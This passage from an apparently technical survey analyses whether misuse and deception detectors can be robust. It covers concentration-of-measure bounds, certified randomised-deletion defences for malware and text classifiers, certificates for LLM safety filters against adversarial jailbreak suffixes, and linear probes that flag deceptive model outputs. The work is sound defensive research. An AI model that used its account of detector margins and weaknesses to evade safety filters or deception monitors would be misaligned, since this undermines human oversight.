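Dai and Gifford point out that this kind of analysis allows robust classes whose share of all images shrinks towards zero as the images get larger. The formula for strings shows why. If ε shrinks exponentially with the length n, then ln(1/ε) grows in proportion to n, and so does the bound, instead of growing in proportion to √n. The bound can then exceed the length of the string, in which case it rules nothing out. For strings of 1,000 tokens, this happens when ε and δ are both about 10⁻²¹⁷.

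Harmful texts are a far smaller fraction of all strings than that. By the earlier estimate, only about one in 10³⁵⁸⁷ strings of 1,000 tokens is typical English text. If every string were equally likely, ε for missed harmful texts in typical English could be no larger than this. Even at that limit, the first term of the bound alone would be about 2,000 substitutions, twice the length of the text.

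The counting argument does not have this gap, but no theorem about all detectors could prove that the nearby unflagged string is harmful, because a perfect detector flags every harmful string.

### Real text is not made of independent tokens

The bounds of 131 and 186 edits assume that tokens are independent, which is false for text. Drawing 1,000 tokens independently, at their usual frequencies in English, would produce a jumble of words that almost never formed a coherent request. The assumption therefore conflicts with the premise that one input in a million is a bad request.

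Applying the theorem to bad inputs alone doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires the tokens to be independent among bad inputs, and harm usually depends on how the words in a text fit together. If the tokens were independent, the formula would give about 82 edits for a miss rate of 1%, leaving out a tenth of the bad inputs.

The dependence between tokens also extends over long distances. *Large language models and the entropy of English* found strong correlations between characters up to about 5 to 10 apart, and weaker ones across thousands of characters. In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) split passages in half and used language models to estimate the mutual information between the halves, which measures how much one half reveals about the other. It would be zero if tokens were independent, but in old books and Wikipedia articles it grew as a power of the passage's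 length, across thousands of tokens. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) notes that the exponents of such power laws vary with the model, the texts and the estimation method, but regards the results as evidence of long-range dependence.

Dependence can destroy concentration altogether. For example, a service's traffic could be half English and half Chinese, with a detector that makes mistakes only on Chinese. Almost all of an English prompt may then have to change to reach the nearest error, even if the detector is wrong on a large share of Chinese prompts.

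Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration inequalities for dependent random variables via the martingale method*, prove a version of the inequality that allows for dependence. They measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far changing one token, with everything before it held fixed, can shift the probabilities of the text from each later position onwards. For each token, they add up the shifts over all later positions and add 1. The largest total multiplies the distances in the bound. If the tokens are independent, this total is 1.

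A factor of 6 would raise the bound of 186 edits above 1,000, so the bound would be trivial for a text of 1,000 tokens. The factor can be much larger for real text, because it depends on the worst case. In a prompt that asks for a translation and then includes it, changing "French" to "German" makes the probability shifts close to 1 at almost every later position, so the factor is close to the length of the text.

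*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* uses images to show why the number of dimensions can be a poor guide to how easy a classifier is to attack when the parts of an input depend on each other. If every pixel in a picture of a digit is replaced with a two-by-two block of identical pixels, the picture has four times as many pixels but no new information. The straight-line distance that suffices to fool every possible classifier doubles, but so does the typical magnitude of the images, so the task is exactly as hard to attack as before. If the pixels were independent, the limit on that distance would not grow with the number of pixels.

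A distribution can be concentrated even when Kontorovich and Ramanan's bound is too weak to prove it, so none of this shows that detectors for text are robust. Researchers therefore have to measure how concentrated real data are.

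## Whether real data meet the assumptions: measurements on images and language-model features

Researchers have measured the concentration of real data mainly on images, because the theorems began as an explanation for the failures of image classifiers.

### Estimating concentration from samples

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, devised a test that needs only a sample of the data. Among all regions that contain at least a given share of the images, the test searches for the one with the fewest images inside it or within a given distance of it. A classifier with that error rate would be hardest to push into an error if its errors filled this region. If most images are still in or near the region, every classifier with that error rate is easy to push into an error. If few are, concentration does not rule out a robust classifier.

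No search can try every region, so they limited theirs to simple shapes. For changes that alter each pixel by up to a fixed amount, the error region is everything outside a set of boxes. For changes limited in Euclidean distance, it is a set of overlapping balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the numbers of shapes and samples grow together. They also tried regions defined by a neural network, for which they had no such proof, and found that the results on training images did not carry over to new ones.

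To place the boxes, their program ranks the training images by distance to their 50th-nearest neighbour, which puts images in crowded areas first. It groups the most crowded 60% to 73% of images into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats everything outside the boxes as errors. It adjusts the number of images it clusters until the required share falls outside the boxes. The program keeps the error region away from crowded areas because a region touching one would be close to everything in it.

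They then compared the regions, at similar error rates, with networks that other researchers had trained to resist small changes. They used two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes).

| Dataset | Permitted change (values run from 0 to 1) | Images in or near the best region found | Images on which attacks fooled the trained network |
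|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 per pixel | 8.3% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | straight-line distance of 1.5 | 2.1% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 29.2% | 53.0% |

For the photographs, concentration can therefore account for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. Either better classifiers are possible or something else makes them hard to learn.

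The true limit may be even more lenient than these figures, because the search may have missed better regions. But even if a well-placed error region exists, it may be infeasible to train a network to make its mistakes only there. The estimates also don't measure how hard an error is to find. Huang (2026) treats that separate question with different mathematics in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*.

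The method is also hard to apply to rare behaviour. The error regions in these experiments contain between 1% and 14% of the images. In the earlier example of a misuse detector, the detector missed one in 100 million inputs, so a sample would need billions of texts to include more than a handful of the missed ones.

### Classifiers err on ambiguous inputs

A limit based on concentration alone ignores labels, so it would stay the same if labels were assigned to images at random. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, show why this makes the limit on robustness too high. Suppose the data form two bell-shaped clusters, one for each class. The error region with the fewest neighbours is a slice on the far side of one cluster, away from the other class. But any sensible classifier gets those points right and makes its mistakes between the clusters,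 where more points are nearby.

They therefore restricted the search to regions where people disagree about the answer. For each image, they define label uncertainty as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share who chose any other label)

An image's uncertainty score is 0 when everyone agrees with its official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. If 60% of people call a picture a cat, which is its official label, and 30% call it a dog, the score is 0.7. More than 80% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images scored below 0.1, based on labels that other researchers had collected from many people. The images that the leading robust networks got wrong averaged between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole set.

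Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right even after the worst permitted change. For classifiers that err on at least 8% of unaltered images, restricting the search to regions with an average ambiguity of at least 0.17 lowered the upper limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to 82%. The best trained network at the time reached 66%, so ambiguity accounted for about a third of the gap between that network and the original 90% limit.

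This measurement also covers only images, but texts can be ambiguous in the same way. A question about a software vulnerability may come from a defender or an attacker, and people would disagree about whether to flag it. If detectors make most of their errors on such texts, a limit that ignores labels will overstate how robust detectors can be. To check this, researchers would need several people to judge each text.

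Zhang and Evans also tested a classifier that gives no answer on the most ambiguous 2% of images. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% that perfect selection would have given. A detector could similarly pass its most ambiguous cases to a human reviewer, although the gain here was small.

### Real image classes fill very little space

Pal and colleagues proved that a classifier can withstand small changes on nearly all images only if at least one class fits almost entirely into a very small volume. An image can withstand changes of size ε only if it lies inside the region the classifier assigns to its class, at least ε from the boundary. In high dimensions, very little of a region's volume is that far inside. If the region were a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, removing an outer layer of thickness 0.01 would leave 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its volume, or about 0.004%, and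 nearly all of the class would have to fit into what remained.

Small volume does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. A robust classifier can also be useless. In an example from Pal and colleagues, 95% of the images are of dogs and 5% are of cats, and a classifier that labels every image "dog" is very robust. The problem is worse for rare behaviour. If one input in a million is bad, a detector that never fires is right 999,999 times in a million, and no edit to the input can change its output.

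Pal and colleagues call a class that fits into a small volume "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure suggests the opposite conclusion. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, use "localized" instead. They measured whether real image classes are localized, using photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated pictures sorted by which of ten generators made them.

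For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides aligned to the directions in which the images vary most. They expressed the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of colour values in an image and the space of all possible images has volume 1. For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels, which makes a typical box about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the whole space, and 2.91 at 96 by 96 pixels. In all three datasets, λ increased with image size, meaning that the classes became more localized.

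Measuring such a box requires more images than there are colour values in an image. The datasets were far too small, with only 300 images for each kind of seed, so the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. Real classes are more varied than altered copies of a few hundred pictures, so the true volumes are probably larger.

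A theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* guarantees that most images lie near the edge of their class, provided that the density of the data has a modest upper limit. For changes of the size that fooled the networks in these experiments, the theorem needs λ to be below roughly 0.0003, but the smallest value measured for any class was 0.66. At the measured values, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a successful attack is negative, so it places no constraint on that probability.

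The networks were still vulnerable, and more so for larger images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, using four designs, four training or defence methods and four image sizes for each dataset. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. As image size increased from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the change needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the generated ones.

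The larger images have 39 times as many pixels. The mean squared change needed to cause an error would stay the same if the extra pixels were only copies of existing ones, and would fall by a factor of 39 if the total straight-line distance to an error stayed the same. The measurements fall between these cases. The total distance grew by a factor of about 2.6 for food and 1.3 for the generated pictures, but it shrank relative to the size of the image, as the counting argument's bound does for longer strings.

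A classifier is therefore not safe just because a theorem's assumptions fail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of the data or from how neural networks work. It is also uncertain whether anything similar holds for text, because enlarging a photograph adds detail to the same scene, whereas a longer transcript usually contains new events.

### Networks' concepts are much broader than human ones

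Another possible explanation is that the images a network classifies as cats include far more than pictures of cats. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they started from random static and changed it step by step in the direction that most raised the network's confidence, until confidence passed 90%.

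They then measured how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_D)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_D²)

Here v₁ to v_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions, chosen so that variation along each is uncorrelated with variation along the others. If all the variation is spread evenly over 10 directions, the ratio is 10.

For a standard network on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions, the ratio was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. The contrast was as large in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Images that strongly matched either "a photo of a bedroom" or a caption of random letters varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. All of these samples looked like static.

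Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains why small changes fool networks. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is close to some part of it. They calculated the effect for a simplified set, an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) placed at random in the space of images. The average squared distance between two random images is about 512. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about 500 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions, but about 50 if it has all 3,072.

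Across 18 networks with different levels of robustness, the more robust ones had concepts of lower dimension, although none had been trained for that. The most robust still had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of real photographs. One network from 2023 reached a robust accuracy of 71%, above the 66% in Zhang and Evans's comparison but below their estimated limit of 82%. In its classes with the lowest dimension, some samples generated from random noise were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer.

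The sampling method ties dimension to distance, which weakens this as evidence about causes. Every search starts from fresh static and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the samples are still almost pure static and vary in nearly every direction, so a network that is easy to fool from static will almost automatically have a high measured dimension. High dimension also doesn't imply large volume, since even a tiny ball has as many dimensions as the space around it.

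The important concept for evading a detector is "harmless". If the set of inputs that a detector confidently treats as harmless extends in almost every direction, a harmful input may be a short distance from it. Salvatore and colleagues did not measure this for text, but they expect that, for any given next token, exponentially many gibberish sequences would lead a language model to assign that token a high probability.

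### Language-model features that vary in few directions

For text, *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on classification tasks. The models came from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The researchers altered the prompts at random in ways that keep the meaning, such as changing the layout or adding typing errors. Layout changes alone cut accuracy by an average of 17% to 26% of its original value, depending on the model. The researchers had chosen tasks on which such changes did some harm, so these figures don't describe tasks in general.

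The size of the effect was surprising, because earlier theory had predicted that random changes rarely matter in high dimensions. But the models' internal features for each task turned out to have a low effective dimension, spanning only 4 or 5 principal components (the main directions of variation).

The argument that errors must be close to everything is weaker in low dimensions. For an error region that covers 1% of a sphere, the upper limit on its average distance from other points rises from a tenth of the radius in 500 dimensions to about the full radius in 5. A theorem that depends on concentration therefore gives only a weak limit for data that really vary in only 5 directions.

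But low dimension also removes a protection against accidents. Suppose that a classifier depends on one direction in feature space. A random step typically moves only 1.6% of its length along that direction in 4,096 dimensions, but 45% in 5 dimensions. An accidental change to an input, such as a typing error or a different layout, can then carry it across the boundary. A detector may therefore miss some harmful inputs even when no attacker is searching for a weakness.

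The measurement covers features within single tasks, and a service's traffic as a whole probably varies in many more directions. Zhou and colleagues did not test attackers, or features related to deception or misuse. A person trying to evade a detector edits text, and an enormous variety of edits may shift the features along even a few directions. Anyone applying the geometric argument to a particular detector, such as a linear probe, should measure the effective dimension on that detector's harmful and harmless inputs.

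### Robustness and model size

Concentration also appears in an argument that robustness is possible but requires a large model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters trained on m examples, each a list of d numbers. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in the model's output per unit of change in its input. A small L means that small edits have small effects. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors,

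L ≥ √(md/p)

About m parameters are enough to fit m examples, but the fitted function is then very jagged, with L at least about √d. Keeping L constant takes about md parameters.

The proof starts with a single smooth function. If the data satisfy isoperimetry, the function's output is close to its average on nearly all inputs, so either the share of inputs where it equals 0 or the share where it equals 1 must be below about e^(−d/L²). If the labels are random, with roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the chance that this function fits all m of them is at most about e^(−md/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − md/L²). This chance is tiny unless L² is at least about md/p.

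The requirement could not be much higher, because m(d + 1) parameters are enough for a simple design that stores every training example and puts a smooth bump of the right height around each one.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. They assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, well below the 784 pixels in each image, and so predicted that a robust network would need 1 million to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust networks appeared at 200,000 to 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they estimated 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about 1 billion. They describe these comparisons as highly speculative.

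The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger but leaves every decision unchanged. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore replace it with the margin averaged over all inputs, whichever class the classifier assigns them. They prove that a classifier that fits noisy labels closely has an average margin of at most about √(p/(md)), apart from a term that shrinks as d grows. With about m parameters, this bound is about 1/√d. A margin that does not shrink with d again requires about md parameters.

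This number of parameters is necessary, but von Berg and colleagues did not prove that it is sufficient. They trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and estimated the average margin by changing each image more and more until the network's answer changed. Wider networks had larger margins, although the growth levelled off. The CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of new images correctly, so the experiment does not show how size affects the margins of an accurate classifier.

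Neither paper measured text. Von Berg and colleagues think their version of the law suits transformers, the type of network behind language models, because it does not require the output to change smoothly with the input. But both laws assume isoperimetry, at least within each part of a mixture, and von Berg and colleagues ask whether the laws fail for data with a small effective dimension.

By a rough calculation, size does not seem to be the main obstacle for detectors built from language models. With 100,000 labelled prompts (m) and activation vectors of 4,000 numbers (d), md is 400 million. If the effective dimension is 5, md is only 500,000. A language model with a billion parameters exceeds both figures, but the law does not guarantee that it will have wide margins.

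A linear probe on the same vectors has about 4,000 parameters, far below either figure. This does not show that the probe is easy to evade, because the law applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels, and a probe this small can fit very little of the noise in 100,000 labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that larger models might also avoid the requirement if their developers stop training once the error reaches the noise level.

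## Detectors with a guaranteed edit distance: malware and short texts

Some detectors come with a proof, called a certificate, that a particular flagged input will stay flagged after up to r edits, whichever edits an attacker chooses. The number r is the certified radius. A flagged input with a certified radius of 100 has a margin of more than 100 edits.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) introduced randomised deletion, a way to build such detectors, and tried it on malware. *CERT-ED* extended the method to text classifiers with more than two possible answers.

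### How randomised deletion works

The method wraps around an ordinary classifier:

1. Make many copies of the input, and delete each token from each copy with probability p.
2. Run the classifier on every thinned copy.
3. Flag the input if the share of copies that the classifier flags is above a threshold, such as 50%.

Classifiers trained on whole inputs usually cope badly with thinned ones, so developers train the classifier on thinned examples.

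To see why this produces a guarantee, suppose that an attacker substitutes r tokens. Imagine thinning the original and the edited version with the same random choices. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all r of the substituted tokens, which leaves two identical copies, and the classifier must give them the same answer. The remaining copies make up a share of 1 − p^r. At worst, the classifier flagged all of them in the original and flags none of them in the edited version. The vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r:

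new vote share ≥ old vote share − 1 + p^r

For insertions and deletions, Huang and colleagues compare the two versions through their longest common subsequence, the longest sequence obtainable from both by deleting tokens. Whenever the random deletions remove everything outside this shared part, the copies again match. Substitutions are the worst case, so the bound covers any mix of r edits. It holds regardless of how the classifier works.

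Suppose the classifier flags 99% of the copies and the threshold is 50%. With p = 0.9, the vote after six edits is at least 0.99 − 1 + 0.9⁶, or 52%, but seven edits could lower it to 47%, so the certified radius is 6. With p = 0.995, the same 99% vote gives a certified radius of 134.

The price is that each copy contains very little. With p = 0.995, a text of 1,000 tokens shrinks to about 5. Even a unanimous vote can certify only about 0.69/(1 − p) edits at a 50% threshold, and a copy of an n-token text keeps about n(1 − p) tokens. The largest share of a text that the method can certify is therefore roughly

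0.69 / (number of tokens that each copy keeps)

The guarantee can cover edits to 14% of the text if each copy keeps 5 tokens, but only 0.7% if each keeps 100.

Five random words are usually enough to identify a text's language, and sometimes its topic, but they rarely show whether an instruction is a recommendation or a warning. More copies don't help, because the classifier judges each copy separately. In the earlier example of a chemistry answer with one dangerous 20-token sentence, about 90% of copies at p = 0.995 would contain no part of that sentence. A majority vote would pass the answer unless the rest of the text also looked suspicious.

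### Malware

Malware detection suits the method because programs are long. Huang and colleagues treated each byte of a Windows program as a token and used MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes. Their main dataset, Sleipnir2, has about 70,000 programs, half of them malicious. They truncated programs at 2 megabytes, and their results imply that a typical program was about 250,000 bytes long. They set the false-alarm rate at 0.5%.

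| Deletion probability p | Accuracy | Median certified radius, in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| no deletion | 98.9% | none | none |
| 0.9 | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 0.995 | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 0.999 | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

With p = 0.995, the detector was both correct and certified against 128 edits on 91% of the test programs. More than 10⁶⁰⁶ other files are within 128 edits of a 10-kilobyte program, so nobody could establish this guarantee by testing each one.

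The median radii are almost at the maximum, so the votes were nearly unanimous. A radius of 137 at p = 0.995 requires a vote of at least 99.7%. The deletion rate therefore limits the guarantee, and a better classifier would hardly raise the median.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a classifier can recognise malware from one byte in 200 because the evidence may be spread throughout a program, as with byte frequencies, or repeated in many places. The dataset may also have made the task easy. Its malicious programs came from a public malware collection, whereas the harmless ones came from software that the researchers had installed on one virtual machine, so the two groups may differ in ways that have little to do with whether they are malicious. Accuracy fell further on VTFeed, a dataset of about 278,000 programs submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal over two weeks. It dropped from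 98.9% to 92.1% at p = 0.97, and to 86.9% at p = 0.99.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show the increase in missed malware, the drawback that matters most to a defender. On Sleipnir2, the ordinary detector missed 1.8% of malicious programs, while the version with p = 0.995 missed 6.8%. An attacker whose program is among the additional misses doesn't need to edit it to evade detection.

A designer who cares only about evasion can get larger margins by lowering the voting threshold. With p = 0.995 and a threshold of 5%, the median certified radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious programs and fell from 137 to 10 for harmless ones. The miss rate stayed near 7% and the false-alarm rate at 0.5% because Huang and colleagues recalibrated the underlying classifier at the same time. This trade suits most malware detectors, since few people want to get a harmless program flagged.

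These radii are useful against some ways of evading a scanner. Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for YARA, a widely used tool that looks for known patterns, and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. Changing those bytes could defeat most of the rules.

But the most effective published attacks on neural malware detectors make far more edits than any certificate here covers. One that moves code within the program changes about 17,000 bytes, and one that appends sections of harmless programs adds about 2 million. Two attacks that alter only a program's header typically change 17 and 58 bytes, which is within the certified radius at p = 0.995, but they succeeded at most 1% of the time even against the ordinary detector.

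In Huang and colleagues' tests with p = 0.97, thinning helped against some attacks outside the certified radius and hurt against others. With thinning, the success rate of the code-moving attack, which had full access to the detector, fell from 74% to 57% on Sleipnir2 programs. The appending attack's success rate fell from 99% to 54% on Sleipnir2 but rose from 76% to 100% on VTFeed. The appending attack can succeed because adding 2 million harmless bytes to a program of 250,000 makes most of the bytes in each thinned copy harmless.

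The method is also slow. Certifying the roughly 13,900 test programs in Sleipnir2 at p = 0.95 took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds each, while the ordinary detector processed them all in 5 minutes. The code was not optimised, though, and a detector in daily use needs only the vote. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies of each program for the vote and another 4,000 to estimate the winning label's share with the precision a certificate needs. Because that share is estimated from a sample, each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

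### Short texts

Ordinary messages and articles are much shorter than programs, so less can be deleted from them. *CERT-ED* tested the method on five collections of English texts, using the language model RoBERTa as the classifier and counting each word as a token.

| Task | Average length, in words | p | Accuracy without deletion | Accuracy with deletion | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
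| News topic | 38 | 0.8 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Film review sentiment | 231 | 0.9 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 0.9 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 0.9 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 0.95 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

The spam messages and film reviews were about the same length and were tested at the same deletion rate. Spam classification lost almost no accuracy and reached the largest possible radius, 6. Sentiment classification lost 5 percentage points of accuracy and reached a radius of only 2, which implies that the winning label for a typical review got only about 69% to 77% of the vote. Signs of spam tend to appear throughout a message, whereas a review's verdict may depend on one adjective or a "not".

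A larger certified radius would be undesirable for properties like these anyway, because changing one word can change the right answer, as with the advice about bleach and ammonia. A classifier certified against that edit would misclassify the edited text.

Thinning also made the classifiers harder to fool in practice. Under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with near-synonyms, the ordinary spam classifier was correct on 36% of messages and the thinned version at p = 0.9 on 95%. On film reviews, the figures were 8% and 54%. Some of this improvement may come from the thinned classifier being slower. It had to read 100 copies of the text for every query, and the researchers counted an attack as a failure if it hadn't succeeded within 10 minutes.

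A single deletion rate doesn't suit texts of very different lengths. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore increases the rate for longer texts, so that each copy keeps roughly the same number of words. If the average text has 230 words and the deletion rate p is 0.9 at that length, a copy keeps 23 words. For a 1,000-word text, the rate can then rise to 97.7%, which raises the largest possible certified radius from 6 substitutions to 29. Compared with a fixed rate, the adaptive methods increased the average certified radius by more than 50% overall and reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. *AdaptDel* acknowledges that edit distance is only a proxy for preserving meaning.

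### Why the certificates are consistent with the counting argument

The counting argument is about most strings in a small set, whereas a certificate applies to one input at a time. The programs and messages that people certify are a tiny share of the strings a detector would flag, so they can all be exceptions to the argument, like the harmful texts in the earlier 100-edit example.

Randomised deletion still leaves many strings near the detector's decision boundary. One substitution can change the vote by at most 1 − p, or half a percentage point when p is 0.995. Substituting bytes in a malicious program one at a time until the detector stops flagging it must therefore produce versions with votes barely above 50%, which have a certified radius of zero. Such strings can greatly outnumber the well-protected programs, though most of them are probably corrupted files that would not run.

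The measured radii are also too small to conflict with the theorem, even if every flagged string had a radius that large. The theorem implies that, for files of 250,000 bytes, about 98% of any small set is within 752 substitutions of a string outside the set. The median radius was 137 at p = 0.995 and 688 at the highest deletion rate tested.

### Certificates for language-model safety filters

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes erase-and-check, an early procedure that gives filters on harmful prompts a guarantee against added tokens. It runs a filter on the prompt and on versions with some tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish at the end to evade it. One of the erased versions is the original request, so erase-and-check is certain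 to flag the longer prompt too. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee held for 92% of a set of harmful prompts.

The guarantee covers only additions, so it no longer applies if an attacker replaces even one word of the original request. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) notes that an attacker can also add more tokens than the limit, and that the procedure requires many runs of the filter. Checking for up to 20 tokens added at the end takes only 21 runs, but if the additions can be anywhere, checking a 100-token prompt for up to three added tokens takes about 167,000.

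Checking more versions also creates more chances for a false alarm. When the procedure could erase up to 20 tokens from the end, it wrongly flagged 3% of safe prompts. At that rate, the service with one million exchanges in the earlier example would get about 30,000 false flags. Some false alarms follow directly from the guarantee. If the procedure can erase a word anywhere, it will flag "You should not mix bleach with ammonia", because erasing "not" leaves dangerous advice.

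Random changes to the prompt can also protect against substitutions. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a safety detector built from GPT-4o by replacing random tokens with others and averaging its answers. The guarantee covered an average of 2.02 substitutions across a set of harmful requests. A detector built from Llama-3-8B reached 6.41, but only for substitutions within a padded region at the end of the prompt.

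Chen and colleagues also showed that masking, which replaces random tokens with a blank symbol, gives the same bound as randomised deletion. They proved that this bound is the best possible using the vote share alone, so a larger guarantee from the same vote requires further knowledge of the classifier. *CluCERT* (2025) instead aims for more decisive votes by replacing random words with others of similar meaning, so that each copy stays readable.

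*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger average certified radius, 14.6 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the prompt, but this guarantee does not hold. A single substituted token would appear in 70% of the copies, so if the classifier misjudged copies containing that token, one edit could change the majority answer. The paper's proof requires the gap between the shares of copies for the two answers to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that a copy contains none of the substituted tokens. For one substitution ρ is 0.3, so the gap would have to exceed 1.4, which is impossible because it can never be more than 1. The stated theorem has a weaker condition, which the proof does not support.

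To reduce the computation needed, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the thousands of model runs behind each certificate with a single run of a test that needs less computation. They calibrate the test on a sample of inputs so that, on average, it wrongly approves an altered input no more than a chosen share of the time, such as 5%. This average is of little use for rare behaviour, because every bad input could be among the permitted failures. A developer could calibrate the test on harmful inputs alone, but would need a sample that represents the inputs attackers will start from.

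Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, do not use edit distance, because a fixed number of edits does not correspond to a fixed change in meaning. They examined three classifiers for toxic text, built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each condenses a text into a single activation vector and scores it as a linear probe would. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts and looked for the lowest-scoring point in each box. That point is easy to calculate exactly, by choosing in each direction the end of the box's range that gives the lower score.

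For all three classifiers, Kezins and colleagues found points inside the boxes that the classifier would pass as non-toxic. These points are weak evidence that anyone can evade the classifiers, because a box in thousands of dimensions has corners far from all the data used to draw it. The lowest-scoring corner takes the worst value in every direction at once, which perhaps no real text does, and they could not turn these points back into text. They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors, which give less weight to such extremes. With the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures depend on how well the fitted distributions describe future toxic texts.

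## Deception probes

Deception probes flag responses in which a language model seems to be lying or misleading someone. A linear probe's margin has an exact formula, so one can calculate when a probe that rarely fires has wide margins.

### How developers train a probe and set its threshold

Many of these probes follow a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

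1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the size of blue whales, and feed it to the model twice, as if the model had written it.
2. Put an instruction before each copy. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive".
3. Record the model's activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five. Leaving out the end stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true.
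4. Fit a weight vector w and an offset b, so that w·x − b tends to be positive for activations x recorded under the deceptive instruction and negative for the others.

The fourth step uses logistic regression, which treats 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x − b))) as the probability that the instruction was deceptive. The regression picks the w and b that make the correct labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. The statement is the same in both copies, so the probe can only use differences in the activations that the instruction caused.

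Like the linear probe for Gemini, this one scores a new response by averaging over its tokens. Half of the training examples are deceptive, so the original b would cause too many false alarms in ordinary use. Developers therefore raise b until the probe fires on only, say, 1% of harmless chat responses.

If x is now the average activation vector of a response, the earlier margin formula gives its distance from the boundary as

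|w·x − b| / ‖w‖

Moving x a distance r directly against w lowers w·x by r‖w‖, and no other move of that length lowers it more.

### Why a flat boundary is the best shape

A linear probe flags every activation on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction, a half-space has the widest margins of any flagged region with the same probability.

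Among sets of a given size in Gaussian space, half-spaces have the least boundary and grow the least when expanded to include every point within a distance r. Expanding the unflagged set this way adds the flagged points whose margin is r or less, so a flat boundary gives the fewest such points. Because this holds for every r, a flat boundary also gives the largest average margin.

For example, three detectors could each flag one in a thousand activation vectors that have 4,096 numbers and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A linear probe would flag vectors above 3.09 standard deviations, and the average flagged vector would lie 0.28 beyond the boundary. That average distance would be 0.26 for a detector that flags values above 3.29 or below −3.29, and 0.20 for one that flags unusually long vectors.

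Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, but the result still holds if one measures distance in each direction in units of the activations' spread in that direction.

### One population or two

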